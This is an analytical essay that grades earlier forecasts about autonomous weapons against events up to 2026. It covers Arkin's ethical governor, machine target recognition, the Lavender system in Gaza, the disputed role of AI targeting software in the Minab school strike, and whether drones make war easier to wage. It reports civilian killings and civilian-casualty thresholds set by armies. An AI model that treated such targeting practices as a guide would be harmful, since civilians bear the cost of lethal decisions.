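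### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students built a prototype of what he called an ethical governor. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that fire the weapon, and it checks each proposal in four steps:

1. The robot's sensors label the target, for example as a combatant, and attach a certainty λ to the label. If λ is below a threshold τ that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire.
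2. The governor checks a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's orders, such as a ban on attacking hospitals. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. At least one order must positively require the attack. Permission is not enough.
4. The governor compares weapons and aiming points, and picks the combination that should do the least harm to civilians and buildings. If even that is too much for the importance of the target, it blocks the attack.

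The team tested the governor on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. In another test, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor selected an aiming point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

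Neither test examined whether a robot could tell soldiers from civilians, because the simulation supplied the label "enemy". The researchers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. This was Sharkey's main objection in 2012. He argued that the governor depended entirely on sensors that others had yet to invent, and that by itself it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank".

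Sharkey also objected to Arkin's vocabulary. One version of the design included "guilt", a number that rose with each violation and disabled the weapons once it passed a limit. Sharkey compared it to a thermostat and thought the word would mislead politicians about what the machine could do. In *Robot warriors*, he later called the governor a paper project that had ended in 2009 with no further results. Arkin had himself described the work as "baby-steps", but saw no fundamental scientific barrier to success.

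### Cows, rifles and umbrellas

Computer vision improved sharply within months of Sharkey's 2012 article. That autumn a University of Toronto team entered ImageNet, a contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories and may make five guesses for each. The team's neural network, a program that learns from examples, got 15.3 per cent of the photographs wrong, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. In 2015 the winning program got 3.6 per cent wrong, compared with about 5 per cent for a person who had trained for the task.

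In 2018 three researchers led by Sara Beery at the California Institute of Technology pointed out that a program could recognise cows in a pasture but miss them on a beach, because it had partly learned to recognise the grass. A weapon could make the same kind of mistake in a landscape missing from its training pictures. But by 2026 ordinary commercial AI models could describe, in full sentences, a photograph of a farmyard or of a girl holding out an ice cream.

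This progress also undermines one of Sharkey's reasons. He argued that a computer needs a written definition, but nobody wrote a definition of a cow for these programs, which learned from many thousands of pictures that people had labelled. The lack of a legal definition of a civilian is therefore less of an obstacle than he thought.

Labelled pictures are harder to produce for civilians, though, because a picture often doesn't show whether someone is a civilian. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) separated the problem of perceiving objects correctly from the problem of judging who is a combatant. A weapon first has to distinguish a person with an assault rifle from a person with a metal tube or a folded umbrella, which has become much easier since 2016. But in many places men who are not fighting carry rifles as a matter of honour, and old tanks stand in playgrounds for children to climb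 on. Sparrow concluded that whether someone is a combatant depends on context, which is often political.

The law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A man lying still may be dead, wounded, asleep or waiting in ambush, and a few seconds of video may not be enough to tell which. When Russian soldiers reportedly surrendered to Ukrainian machines in July 2025, people were watching through the cameras and could accept the surrender.

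The software known to be in use does much less than tell soldiers from civilians. Terminal guidance tracks a target that a human has usually chosen, and the Molniya's code listed types of object to attack. Both are better than the BLU-108, which could not tell a bus from an army lorry. But recognising a type of vehicle does not show why it is there, and Ukrainian soldiers and civilians both drive pickup trucks. Even telling the two armies apart can be difficult, because both use the same Soviet models of tank.

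A large AI model can reason about context to some extent, and might well recognise a funeral. But such models run in data centres, and an attack drone of this kind has a small computer and often no radio link. The obstacle in 2026 is therefore partly the size and cost of the computer. Sharkey did not mention this obstacle, and computers tend to get smaller and cheaper quickly.

### How often the machines are wrong

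Neither Russia nor Ukraine has published how often its software picks the wrong object or person in combat. The hit rates that soldiers and analysts quote measure how often a drone reaches its intended target, so a strike on a family car counts as a hit if the drone was aiming at the car.

The nearest public figures come from systems that advise people. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding targets in images, was right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The software has probably improved since, but a tank is far easier to identify than a fighter in ordinary clothes.

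The only comparable figure for people comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely individuals were to belong to an armed group. A check of several hundred cases reportedly found it wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database. Lavender relied on records about people rather than camera images, so the figure is weak evidence of what a drone could judge by sight.

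Even a low error rate can be disastrous where civilians far outnumber soldiers. Suppose that software labels 95 per cent of soldiers and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. In a town with 20 soldiers among 1,000 people, it would label 19 soldiers and 49 of the 980 civilians as targets, so nearly three-quarters of its targets would be civilians. On a stretch of front with 980 soldiers and 20 civilians, the same software would label 931 soldiers and one civilian as targets.

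The arithmetic supports Sharkey's concession about wars between uniformed armies. It also fits Sparrow's view in 2016. He thought that confining autonomous weapons to narrow settings could make it much easier to tell legitimate targets from others, and that using them against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, was unlikely to be ethical for the foreseeable future. He still supported a ban, even for the narrow settings, because he thought such weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. Around 2013 Arkin called an outright ban premature, but he supported a moratorium until the robots met international standards. He wrote that his own robots were meant for tightly limited situations in wars between states.

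### Weighing civilian lives

In 2012 Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aiming point that will do the least damage, and the American military already used software for this, nicknamed "bugsplat". The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all. He gave the example of a target near a school with 200 children. Good software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50, but it could not determine whether the target was worth the deaths of 50 children.

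Arkin's governor solves only the easy problem. Its table sets how much civilian harm it will accept, from none to high, for targets rated 1 to 5 in importance. But Arkin's team called the values purely hypothetical, and a person would have to supply the real ones.

An army could certainly supply the numbers. Two sources told +972 that the Israeli army had at one stage allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. The military denied having such a policy. A number like that would be easy to program, but it would ignore most of what the law requires a commander to consider, such as whether the attack could wait until children had gone home. Sharkey's claim that no objective measure exists was true in 2008 and is still true in 2026. As he acknowledged, human commanders have no such measure either, so its absence does not by itself prove that people decide better than machines.

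### Kherson

Arkin's forecast compares machines with people, and the best-documented evidence of how people perform in the drone war comes from Kherson. Russian troops withdrew from this southern Ukrainian city in November 2022 to the opposite bank of the Dnipro, within easy range of small drones. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that short-range Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians and injured hundreds more in and around the city since July 2024.

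The operators could see their victims on live video. They attacked people walking, cycling or driving, and also struck ambulances. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of them posted on Russian Telegram channels, often with threats of more attacks. It concluded that the attacks were deliberate and amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. That October it extended the finding to parts of two neighbouring regions, and put the total at more than 200 dead and 2,000 injured. Russia did not cooperate with the commission. The commission also could not verify Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks because it had no access to the occupied areas.

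The attacks in Kherson support Arkin's low opinion of human conduct in war but fit his explanation less well. The operators were across a river, and a cyclist was no danger to them, so fear can hardly have been the main cause. The attacks also went on for months, which suggests policy more than sudden anger. Arkin had warned in 2010 that distance makes killing easier, and his long list of reasons why people kill civilians included punishment and the belief that it helps to win. He thought artificial intelligence would not reason this way. But an army that wants to terrorise a city can leave the prohibitions out of the software or add bicycles to the list of targets.

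The findings are also awkward for Sharkey, who wanted people to keep direct control of lethal force. People had that control in Kherson, and they used their eyesight and common sense to identify civilians and hunt them. Sharkey never claimed that soldiers always behave well. He proposed better ethical training and monitoring as the remedy, which could work in an army that wants to obey the law.

The evidence from Kherson doesn't show that machines would do better. Nobody knows how many Russian operators saw a civilian and held their fire, so there is no human error rate to compare with a machine's. A fair test would give operators and machines the same video, orders and time to decide, but nobody has published one.

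### Grades

| Part | Sharkey on objects | Sharkey on civilians | Sharkey on proportionality | Arkin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Not borne out: software now recognises ordinary objects well | Not gradable before 2034, but consistent with known weapons so far | Borne out: there is still no objective measure | Not gradable: "ultimately" has no date |
| Mechanism | Not gradable: he gave no reason why the limit would last | Partly borne out: context is still an obstacle, the missing definition much less so | Borne out: people still have to supply the values | Partly borne out: human conduct was as bad as he feared, but fear and anger explain little of Kherson |
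| Timing | Not gradable: no date | Not gradable until 2034 or 2059 | Not gradable: no date | Not gradable, though "not soon" has held so far |
| Scale | Not gradable | Not gradable | Not gradable | Not gradable |
| Actor | Not gradable | Partly borne out: national armies, but in a war between states and not against insurgents | Not gradable | Not gradable: no army is known to use an ethical governor |

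Sharkey's forecast of "at least 50 years" would be wrong if someone demonstrated a machine that could reliably tell soldiers from civilians before 2059. Nobody has, but the forecast looks much less safe than it did in 2009, because one of the obstacles he named, perception, has mostly gone. The reports of the briefing don't explain why he chose fifty years. His 25-year forecast was better, because it concerned weapons in use, and seventeen years later no known weapon can make that distinction.

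Arkin hedged his forecast so heavily that almost nothing could have refuted it by now. He was right that target identification was a daunting problem and that the first uses would come before it was solved. No field test has yet supported his claim that robots can outperform soldiers.

Armies had not introduced autonomous attack by 2020, so Altmann's forecast of a marked rise in civilian casualties remains open until 2030. The three deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a tiny share of civilian deaths in the Ukraine war.

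## The forecast that no one could be held responsible

Sparrow was mainly concerned with machines that were far more independent than the Molniya and might decide by themselves to kill people they should have spared. He argued that nobody could then fairly be blamed. Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had called this kind of situation a responsibility gap in 2004. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), Simpson and Müller considered Sparrow's version of the argument the most important one against such weapons, although they rejected it.

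### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have put down their weapons to surrender. The machine is working properly, understands the situation, and has a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

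The argument has three steps:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon chooses whom to kill, the programmer, the commander and the machine all fail to meet this condition.
3. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

His main reason for the first step was respect. He wrote that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. His practical reason was that prosecutors need a defendant. He accepted that accidents happen in every war, but he objected to weapons that would typically leave nobody to blame, a fault he thought landmines already had.

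Sparrow gave two reasons for not holding the programmer responsible. The manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army takes on the risk. A machine that learns from experience may also do things that its makers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compared the makers to parents, whom we do not blame for what their grown-up children do.

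Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepted this for the weapons of his time. But if a machine really makes its own decisions, Sparrow thought it unfair to punish the officer who sent it, because the officer does not control those decisions. Punishing the machine would be pointless unless it could suffer in a way that mattered morally. If it could, we should mourn its death as we would a human soldier's, and sending it to war in place of a human would gain nothing.

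Sparrow's closest comparison was with child soldiers. Children make choices, so the adults who command them do not fully control what they do, but the children understand too little to be blamed. He expected robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

He added that a version of the problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. If a fighter pilot shoots down an aircraft because a computer wrongly labelled it hostile, it is unclear how far we can blame the pilot. This remark matters more in 2026 than the rest of the argument, because armies adopted software that advises people long before they had anything like the aircraft he imagined.

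### Three replies

Simpson and Müller disputed the comparison with children. They thought Joseph Kony, the leader of the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him were clearly responsible for the killings by the group's child soldiers. An adult who gives a child a weapon is negligent, like someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone, and so would be a general who deployed a robot that was not fit for the task.

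This works well for reckless generals, but it helps less with a careful general whose thoroughly tested robot does something terrible that nobody could have foreseen. Simpson and Müller borrowed an idea from engineering for that case. A bridge has to withstand certain loads and floods, and if a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, the deaths may be nobody's fault. They called a machine's required reliability its tolerance level. For a robot, it might allow one civilian death for every 100 enemy fighters attacked.

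They therefore accepted that some killings would leave nobody to blame, but denied that this makes the weapon wrong. They required that an army with robots pose less risk to civilians on the other side than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They also wanted governments to test and license the machines.

No government is known to have shown that a weapon meets these conditions. The comparison also has to cover the whole war, because cheap machines let an army attack more often. If robots halved the civilian deaths per attack but the army attacked three times as often, r₂ would be one and a half times r₁.

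In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) accepted Sparrow's first step but looked for another person to blame. They proposed a "blank check", in which a president or general would agree in advance to take the punishment for whatever the robots did, much as a ship's captain answers for the crew. They argued that this would be fair because the person had freely consented, and that the robots should not be deployed if nobody was willing to sign.

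Consent makes the punishment less unfair but does not make the person guilty of the act, and Champagne and Tonkens acknowledged that the scheme resembles scapegoating. It also needs an institution willing to punish a president or a general. No army is known to have adopted it.

They also pointed out that Sparrow's argument covers only a "very restricted" range of robots, those that can choose their own goals but cannot suffer. None existed in 2013, and no known weapon fits that description in 2026. By Sparrow's own reasoning, the Molniya resembles artillery, and the Russians who sent one to Zaporizhzhia are responsible for the deaths there. The AI models that now advise armies are somewhat closer to Sparrow's description, since their makers cannot fully predict what they will do, but people still decide whether to act on the advice.

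Simpson and Müller thought it feasible that within a decade robots could accurately tell armoured vehicles and artillery from unarmoured vehicles, and they named the border of eastern Ukraine as a place to use them. The forecast has been partly borne out. Software in use by 2025 could recognise types of vehicle, but nobody has published figures on how accurately it does so in combat.

### What events can settle

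No event can confirm or refute the claim that nobody could *fairly* be blamed. If a court convicted a general for what an autonomous weapon did, Sparrow could say the verdict was unjust, and if everyone went free, his critics could say the court should have convicted the general.

The factual forecast is that no one would be held to account for killings because nobody could say who was responsible. Sparrow came close to making this forecast when he wrote that being unable to identify the culprits would make prosecution "moot". He never said how often this would happen, and he expected armies to go on blaming commanders. Testing the forecast on software that advises people means checking whether anyone was held to account for a killing, and whether anyone would have been without the software.

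### Targeting software in Gaza

Sources told +972 that Lavender, the Israeli system for rating suspects, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The military replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the sources are right, these officers were in much the same position as Sparrow's pilot. They approved each killing but relied on a computer for almost everything they knew about the person. It is hard to put the whole blame on someone who had 20 seconds and orders to trust the machine. But other people had decided how much time to allow, how many bystanders an attack could kill, and whether to keep using the system despite its reported error rate of 10 per cent. That last decision amounted to setting a tolerance level much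 looser than the one in Simpson and Müller's example.

No officer is publicly known to have been punished for a killing that began with a Lavender recommendation. That is weak evidence of a responsibility gap, because the Israeli army seldom punished anyone in this war, whatever method it had used. The British research group Action on Armed Violence examined 52 reported Israeli investigations into alleged abuses between October 2023 and June 2025. In 46 of them the army had found no fault or had announced no outcome. The only prison sentence was for abusing detainees.

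The Israeli army acted quickly in one case. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen, six of them foreigners, and within four days it had dismissed two officers. The case shows that the army could trace a decision within days when its allies demanded an answer. Nobody has reported that the Lavender software chose those targets, so the case isn't evidence that software makes decisions harder to trace.

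### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified by name at least 157 people who died there, 123 of them children. Iranian state media at first gave a higher total, and a local prosecutor later put it at 156.

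The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards. It got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool not linked to the military's official target database, according to The Decoder, a technology news site, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. People reviewed the site several times afterwards without correcting the database.

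The commanders may also have had a warning. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July, Cohen cites sources who say that databases contained alerts that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

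The role of artificial intelligence is disputed. The American military was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officials said it identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Maven reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) wrote in March that Claude "does not directly create targets" and helps intelligence officers find points of interest. The officials it cited thought the mistake was probably an ordinary human error and had little to do with new technology.

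By September the explanation had changed somewhat. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. The officials listed too much reliance on AI as one cause, alongside old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts, so the headline is too strong. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs the war, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one.

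Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision. He also said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). Both companies have an interest in the answer, and neither statement rules out that the software passed on a bad entry from the database.

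These accounts are compatible. People left the school in the database as a naval building, and software that turns a database into a long list of targets can carry such a mistake into a missile strike, with less time for anyone to notice it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up such errors.

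Minab is nevertheless a poor example of Sparrow's gap. His pilot had no reason to doubt the computer, whereas these commanders reportedly ignored alerts that their information was old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied the ordinary legal standard and concluded that the military had failed to take all feasible precautions.

But no one has answered for the strike in public. Investigators interviewed the service members involved, and an officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April. An official told Cohen that the command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a result that each can blame the others. Donald Trump said in July that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October the Pentagon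 was planning to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote.

### Strikes without such software

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew in Kabul followed a white Toyota for about eight hours. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb attack for the Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Nobody has reported that software chose him. The Pentagon first defended the strike, then called it a tragic mistake after journalists showed who he was. An Air Force inspector blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach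 of the law, and that December the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, decided that nobody would be punished.

Two older cases also belong in the comparison. The *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, and in 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz.

| Strike | AI in targeting | Deaths | Official account | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | None | 290 | Navy report within two months | None; the captain later received a medal |
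| Kunduz, 2015 | None reported | 42 | Redacted report after seven months | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted |
| Kabul, 2021 | None reported | 10 | Admission after 19 days, findings after two months | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Maven, role disputed | At least 157 | None after nine months | None made public |

All four are well known because they were so bad, so they don't give a rate for strikes in general. They show that American personnel often went unpunished for killing civilians before software helped to choose the targets. If nobody is ever punished for Minab, that will be the usual outcome. The silence is unusual, and the reported reasons for it are an election, an ongoing war, and a White House that wants to hear that the war has gone well. Software may have lengthened the inquiry by adding another layer to examine, but none of the officials quoted has said that it prevented investigators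 from finding out who decided.

### Whom people blame

In experiments, people often readily blame machines, although Sparrow assumed they would find it hard to take the idea of a guilty machine seriously. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes an experiment by Kahn and colleagues (2012), in which 40 students played a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot wrongly told every student that they had lost. 65 per cent held it at least somewhat accountable, though less than they would have held a person, and nobody thought a vending machine could be accountable. However, losing a small prize is very different from a killing.

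In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2019) asked people about a missile strike on a terrorist compound that might also kill a child. A human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone decided whether to fire. Across three surveys, 72 per cent of respondents were willing to judge the AI morally and 51 per cent the drone. Respondents blamed the human pilot less for launching the strike than for cancelling it, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command. They did not excuse the machines for launching in the same way.

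In an earlier survey experiment, Walsh (2015, *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons*) found that respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon caused the harm. They also blamed the weapon's designers and programmers.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) presented Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers to participants from the United States, Japan and Germany. Many were willing to hold the machine morally responsible. Participants also blamed the humans involved less when a machine had made the decision. This gives some support to the fear that machines would shield their users from blame. But this protection lies in public opinion and comes from people blaming the machine too readily, which is almost the reverse of what Sparrow had in mind.

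Something similar may have happened after Minab. GZERO Media noted that AI attracts attention when things go wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it, and that Democrats in Congress soon called for an inquiry into whether Maven was involved. An official who had ignored a warning would have reason to welcome that question. But the lawmakers also demanded the full findings, so in this case their suspicion of the software didn't stop them from trying to hold people responsible.

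### Grades

The two columns separate the weapons that Sparrow mainly wrote about from the software in his remark about the pilot.

| Part | Weapons that make their own decisions | Software that advises people |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Not gradable: no army has the machines he described | Partly borne out: killings went unanswered, but they often had before |
| Mechanism | Not gradable | Mostly unsupported, so not borne out: secrecy and leniency explain the known cases better than doubt about who decided |
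| Timing | Not gradable: no date | Not gradable: no date |
| Scale | Not gradable: no figure | Not gradable: no figure |
| Actor | Not gradable | Partly borne out: national armies, but with intelligence officers and lists of targets instead of pilots in combat |

Sparrow thought that armies would have to choose between leaving victims without justice and punishing officers for decisions they had not controlled. There is no known case of an officer being punished for such a decision. He was cautious about advisory software, asking only whether the pilot would still be responsible. That question is still worth asking about an officer who has 20 seconds to approve a target.

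## The forecast that war would become easier to start and to wage

The drone crew that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021 was in no danger from the people it was watching. Several writers who warned about drones expected such safety to make governments more willing to use force, and thought it might also make operators more willing to kill.

### The argument

In *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), Asaro asked whether robots would lower the barriers to going to war. He concluded that robot soldiers are neither "completely morally acceptable nor completely morally unacceptable", as quoted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*.

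Singer made the forecast more directly in February 2009, in a talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. He said the United States no longer drafted soldiers, declared wars, sold war bonds or raised taxes to pay for fighting, and that machines were now replacing Americans whose families would have worried about them. He thought the bars to war were already falling and that the machines might be "dropping them to the ground".

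In an AFP report of February 2008, Sharkey used the phrase "risk-free war" to describe what military leaders wanted from autonomous robots. He made his own forecast later, in *Killing Made Easy*, where he wrote that robots might eventually replace human combatants and that "killing will become so much easier".

The forecast assumes that voters have less reason to object when drones spare their own country's soldiers, and that leaders who expect fewer objections order more attacks. Singer wrote of politicians who could avoid the consequences of the "condolence letter", in a passage that the political scientist James Walsh quoted in The American Prospect. But voters may care more about whether an attack will work than about who is at risk, and leaders may have other reasons to hold back.

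### Whether the public objects less

Two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 show why the idea seemed plausible. In June, Bosnian Serb forces shot down an American F-16, and the pilot, Scott O'Grady, hid for six days before marines rescued him. That was a major news story, but few people noticed when the Americans lost a Predator drone there in August.

CNAS's *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* describes a 2016 survey experiment in which half the respondents answered questions about drones and the other half answered the same questions about crewed aircraft. Among 259 Americans recruited online, almost 52 per cent of those asked about drones approved of sending them over disputed territory where the enemy had an even chance of shooting them down. Approval was about ten points lower for crewed aircraft. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant among 263 Indians and among 656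 people who knew more about security, nearly half of whom had served in the military.

A gap of ten points is modest, and the pilot's safety may not be the reason for it. People who read about a drone strike may also picture a small target and a good chance of success, because governments tend to use drones for such missions. In a 2018 book, Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found that Americans preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops. McDonald and Walsh argued in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) that results like these may be overstated, because the choice of weapon depends on the kind of conflict. When they allowed for this, support was no different for drones than for ground troops. FORRT's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* records the later study as a failed replication, though it is closer to a correction, since Walsh worked on both and the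 second was designed to address a particular flaw.

Voters have also resisted an attack that carried very little risk to their own forces. In 2012, Singer wrote in *The New York Times* that unmanned technology "removes the last political barriers to war". In August 2013, after a chemical attack near Damascus, Obama planned to strike Syria with long-range missiles and promised not to send ground troops. More Americans opposed the plan than supported it. The British parliament voted against taking part, Congress looked likely to refuse as well, and Obama instead accepted a Russian proposal to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

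### When someone shoots the drone down

Leaders may respond to low risk more than voters do. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) cites studies in which American presidents and security officials were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's own experiment examined what happens if an enemy shoots the aircraft down.

He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that it was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12, a small crewed aircraft, and that all four people on board had died.

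None of the four drone teams recommended attacking Katunia, and all three MC-12 teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended an attack anyway, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35. Seven teams are too few to support much more than that, and Lin-Greenberg relied mainly on what the participants said. Someone on one drone team asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" Another suggested sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel considering the loss of the MC-12 said "the gloves are off", and two of the three MC-12 teams planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

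Most of the drone teams still worried that the loss would make the United States look weak, so they proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. Lin-Greenberg also tested a similar scenario on 158 American officers, who on average wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

CNAS found the same among its American respondents. If the enemy shot down a drone, 23 per cent said they would shoot down the next enemy aircraft, compared with 64 per cent if it shot down a crewed aircraft. But 72 per cent said they would shoot down an intruding drone, compared with 45 per cent for a crewed aircraft. In an earlier draft, Lin-Greenberg argued that drones make the use of force more frequent but help to limit escalation. Singer and Sharkey had written mainly about the more frequent use of force.

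Several real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly respond. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran destroyed an American drone worth $130 million in June 2019, Trump said that a person on board would have made "a big, big difference", and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. NATO aircraft shot some of them down, and neither side escalated further.

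Only machines were lost in the milder cases. When a militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan in January 2024, the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response. The pattern may also be weaker in some countries. Indian respondents were much more willing than Americans to retaliate for the loss of a drone, and the difference between their willingness to retaliate for a drone and for a crewed aircraft was small enough to be chance.

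### American strikes outside declared wars

The best evidence that drones made force easier to use comes from the American campaigns in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. George W. Bush's administration carried out 61 strikes there, 48 of them in Pakistan, according to Defense Priorities' *Reevaluating US targeted killing policy* (2024). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, independently counted 57 strikes under Bush and 563 under Obama.

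The safety of drone crews cannot by itself explain how often the CIA struck in Pakistan, because the crews were equally safe throughout while the number of strikes rose and fell. The CIA had armed Predators from 2001 but made only four strikes there in 2007. The number rose to about 35 in 2008, still under Bush, after new rules let the CIA attack unidentified groups of men who behaved like militants. It reached about 120 in 2010, then fell to 48 by 2012 as civilian deaths drew more criticism in Pakistan and American officials tightened the rules. The crews' safety was probably a condition for the campaign, though, because it is hard to imagine Bush or Obama sending commandos into Pakistan twice a week.

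Officials have also cited the safety of American forces to argue that attacks could continue without Congress's approval. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must normally end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In June 2011 Obama's administration told Congress that the American part in the Libyan war did not count as hostilities, partly because American forces faced no serious threat of casualties. American drones made 145 attacks there between April and October. In the autumn of 2025, Trump's administration made a similar argument about its attacks on boats it said were smuggling drugs. An official said most of the attacks came from drones, which were launched too far away for the boats' crews to endanger Americans.

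This is close to what Singer feared, except that the obstacle was Congress instead of the voters. Heyns, Alston's successor at the United Nations, wrote in his 2013 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* that drones "can make it easier" for states to use deadly force in other countries. That wording fits the American record well.

But governments could attack at little risk to their own forces before they had armed drones. In 1998 Bill Clinton fired cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan, and in 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days without losing anyone in combat. Some drone strikes must have replaced missile strikes, bombings or raids that would have happened anyway. A drone strike that replaces a larger attack does not make force more common.

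To settle the question, a study would have to count every use of force, with any weapon, by governments that acquired armed drones and by similar governments that did not. Governments often buy drones because they already expect to fight, and the study would have to allow for that. It could compare countries whose orders a seller approved with countries it refused for reasons unrelated to their chances of going to war. If attacks of all kinds rose only in the countries that got drones, and rose most where attacking without drones would have killed many of the attacker's soldiers, that would be good evidence that governments attacked more because drones kept their soldiers safe.

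### Full-scale wars

Asaro and Singer were writing about war, which is much larger than a campaign of single strikes. The best candidate for a war that drones made easier to start is Azerbaijan's 2020 attack on Armenian forces, soon after it bought Turkish drones. Lin-Greenberg cites another political scientist, Jason Lyall, who argues that drones make it easier to escalate frozen conflicts like this one. But Azerbaijan lost about 2,900 soldiers in 44 days. The drones may have encouraged its leaders by making victory look likely, which is not the mechanism Singer described.

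Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers and few armed drones, so drones are very unlikely to have made it more willing to start the war. The enormous losses since then show that a war full of drones can be extremely dangerous for soldiers. They do not refute Singer's warning, which was about a country that can fight without risking its own people, because neither side in Ukraine can do that. A country gets that safety only if its enemy cannot strike back in the same way.

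Low risk to their own forces may well have made it easier for the United States and Israel to attack Iran in 2026, but crewed aircraft and missiles are also fairly safe to use against an enemy with weak air defences.

Drones have probably made the war in Ukraine easier to continue. Ukraine can hold its front with far fewer soldiers than it would need without them, and Russia can bomb cities every night without risking a pilot. Neither Asaro nor Singer emphasized this possibility, and the effect has helped the country under attack at least as much as the invader.

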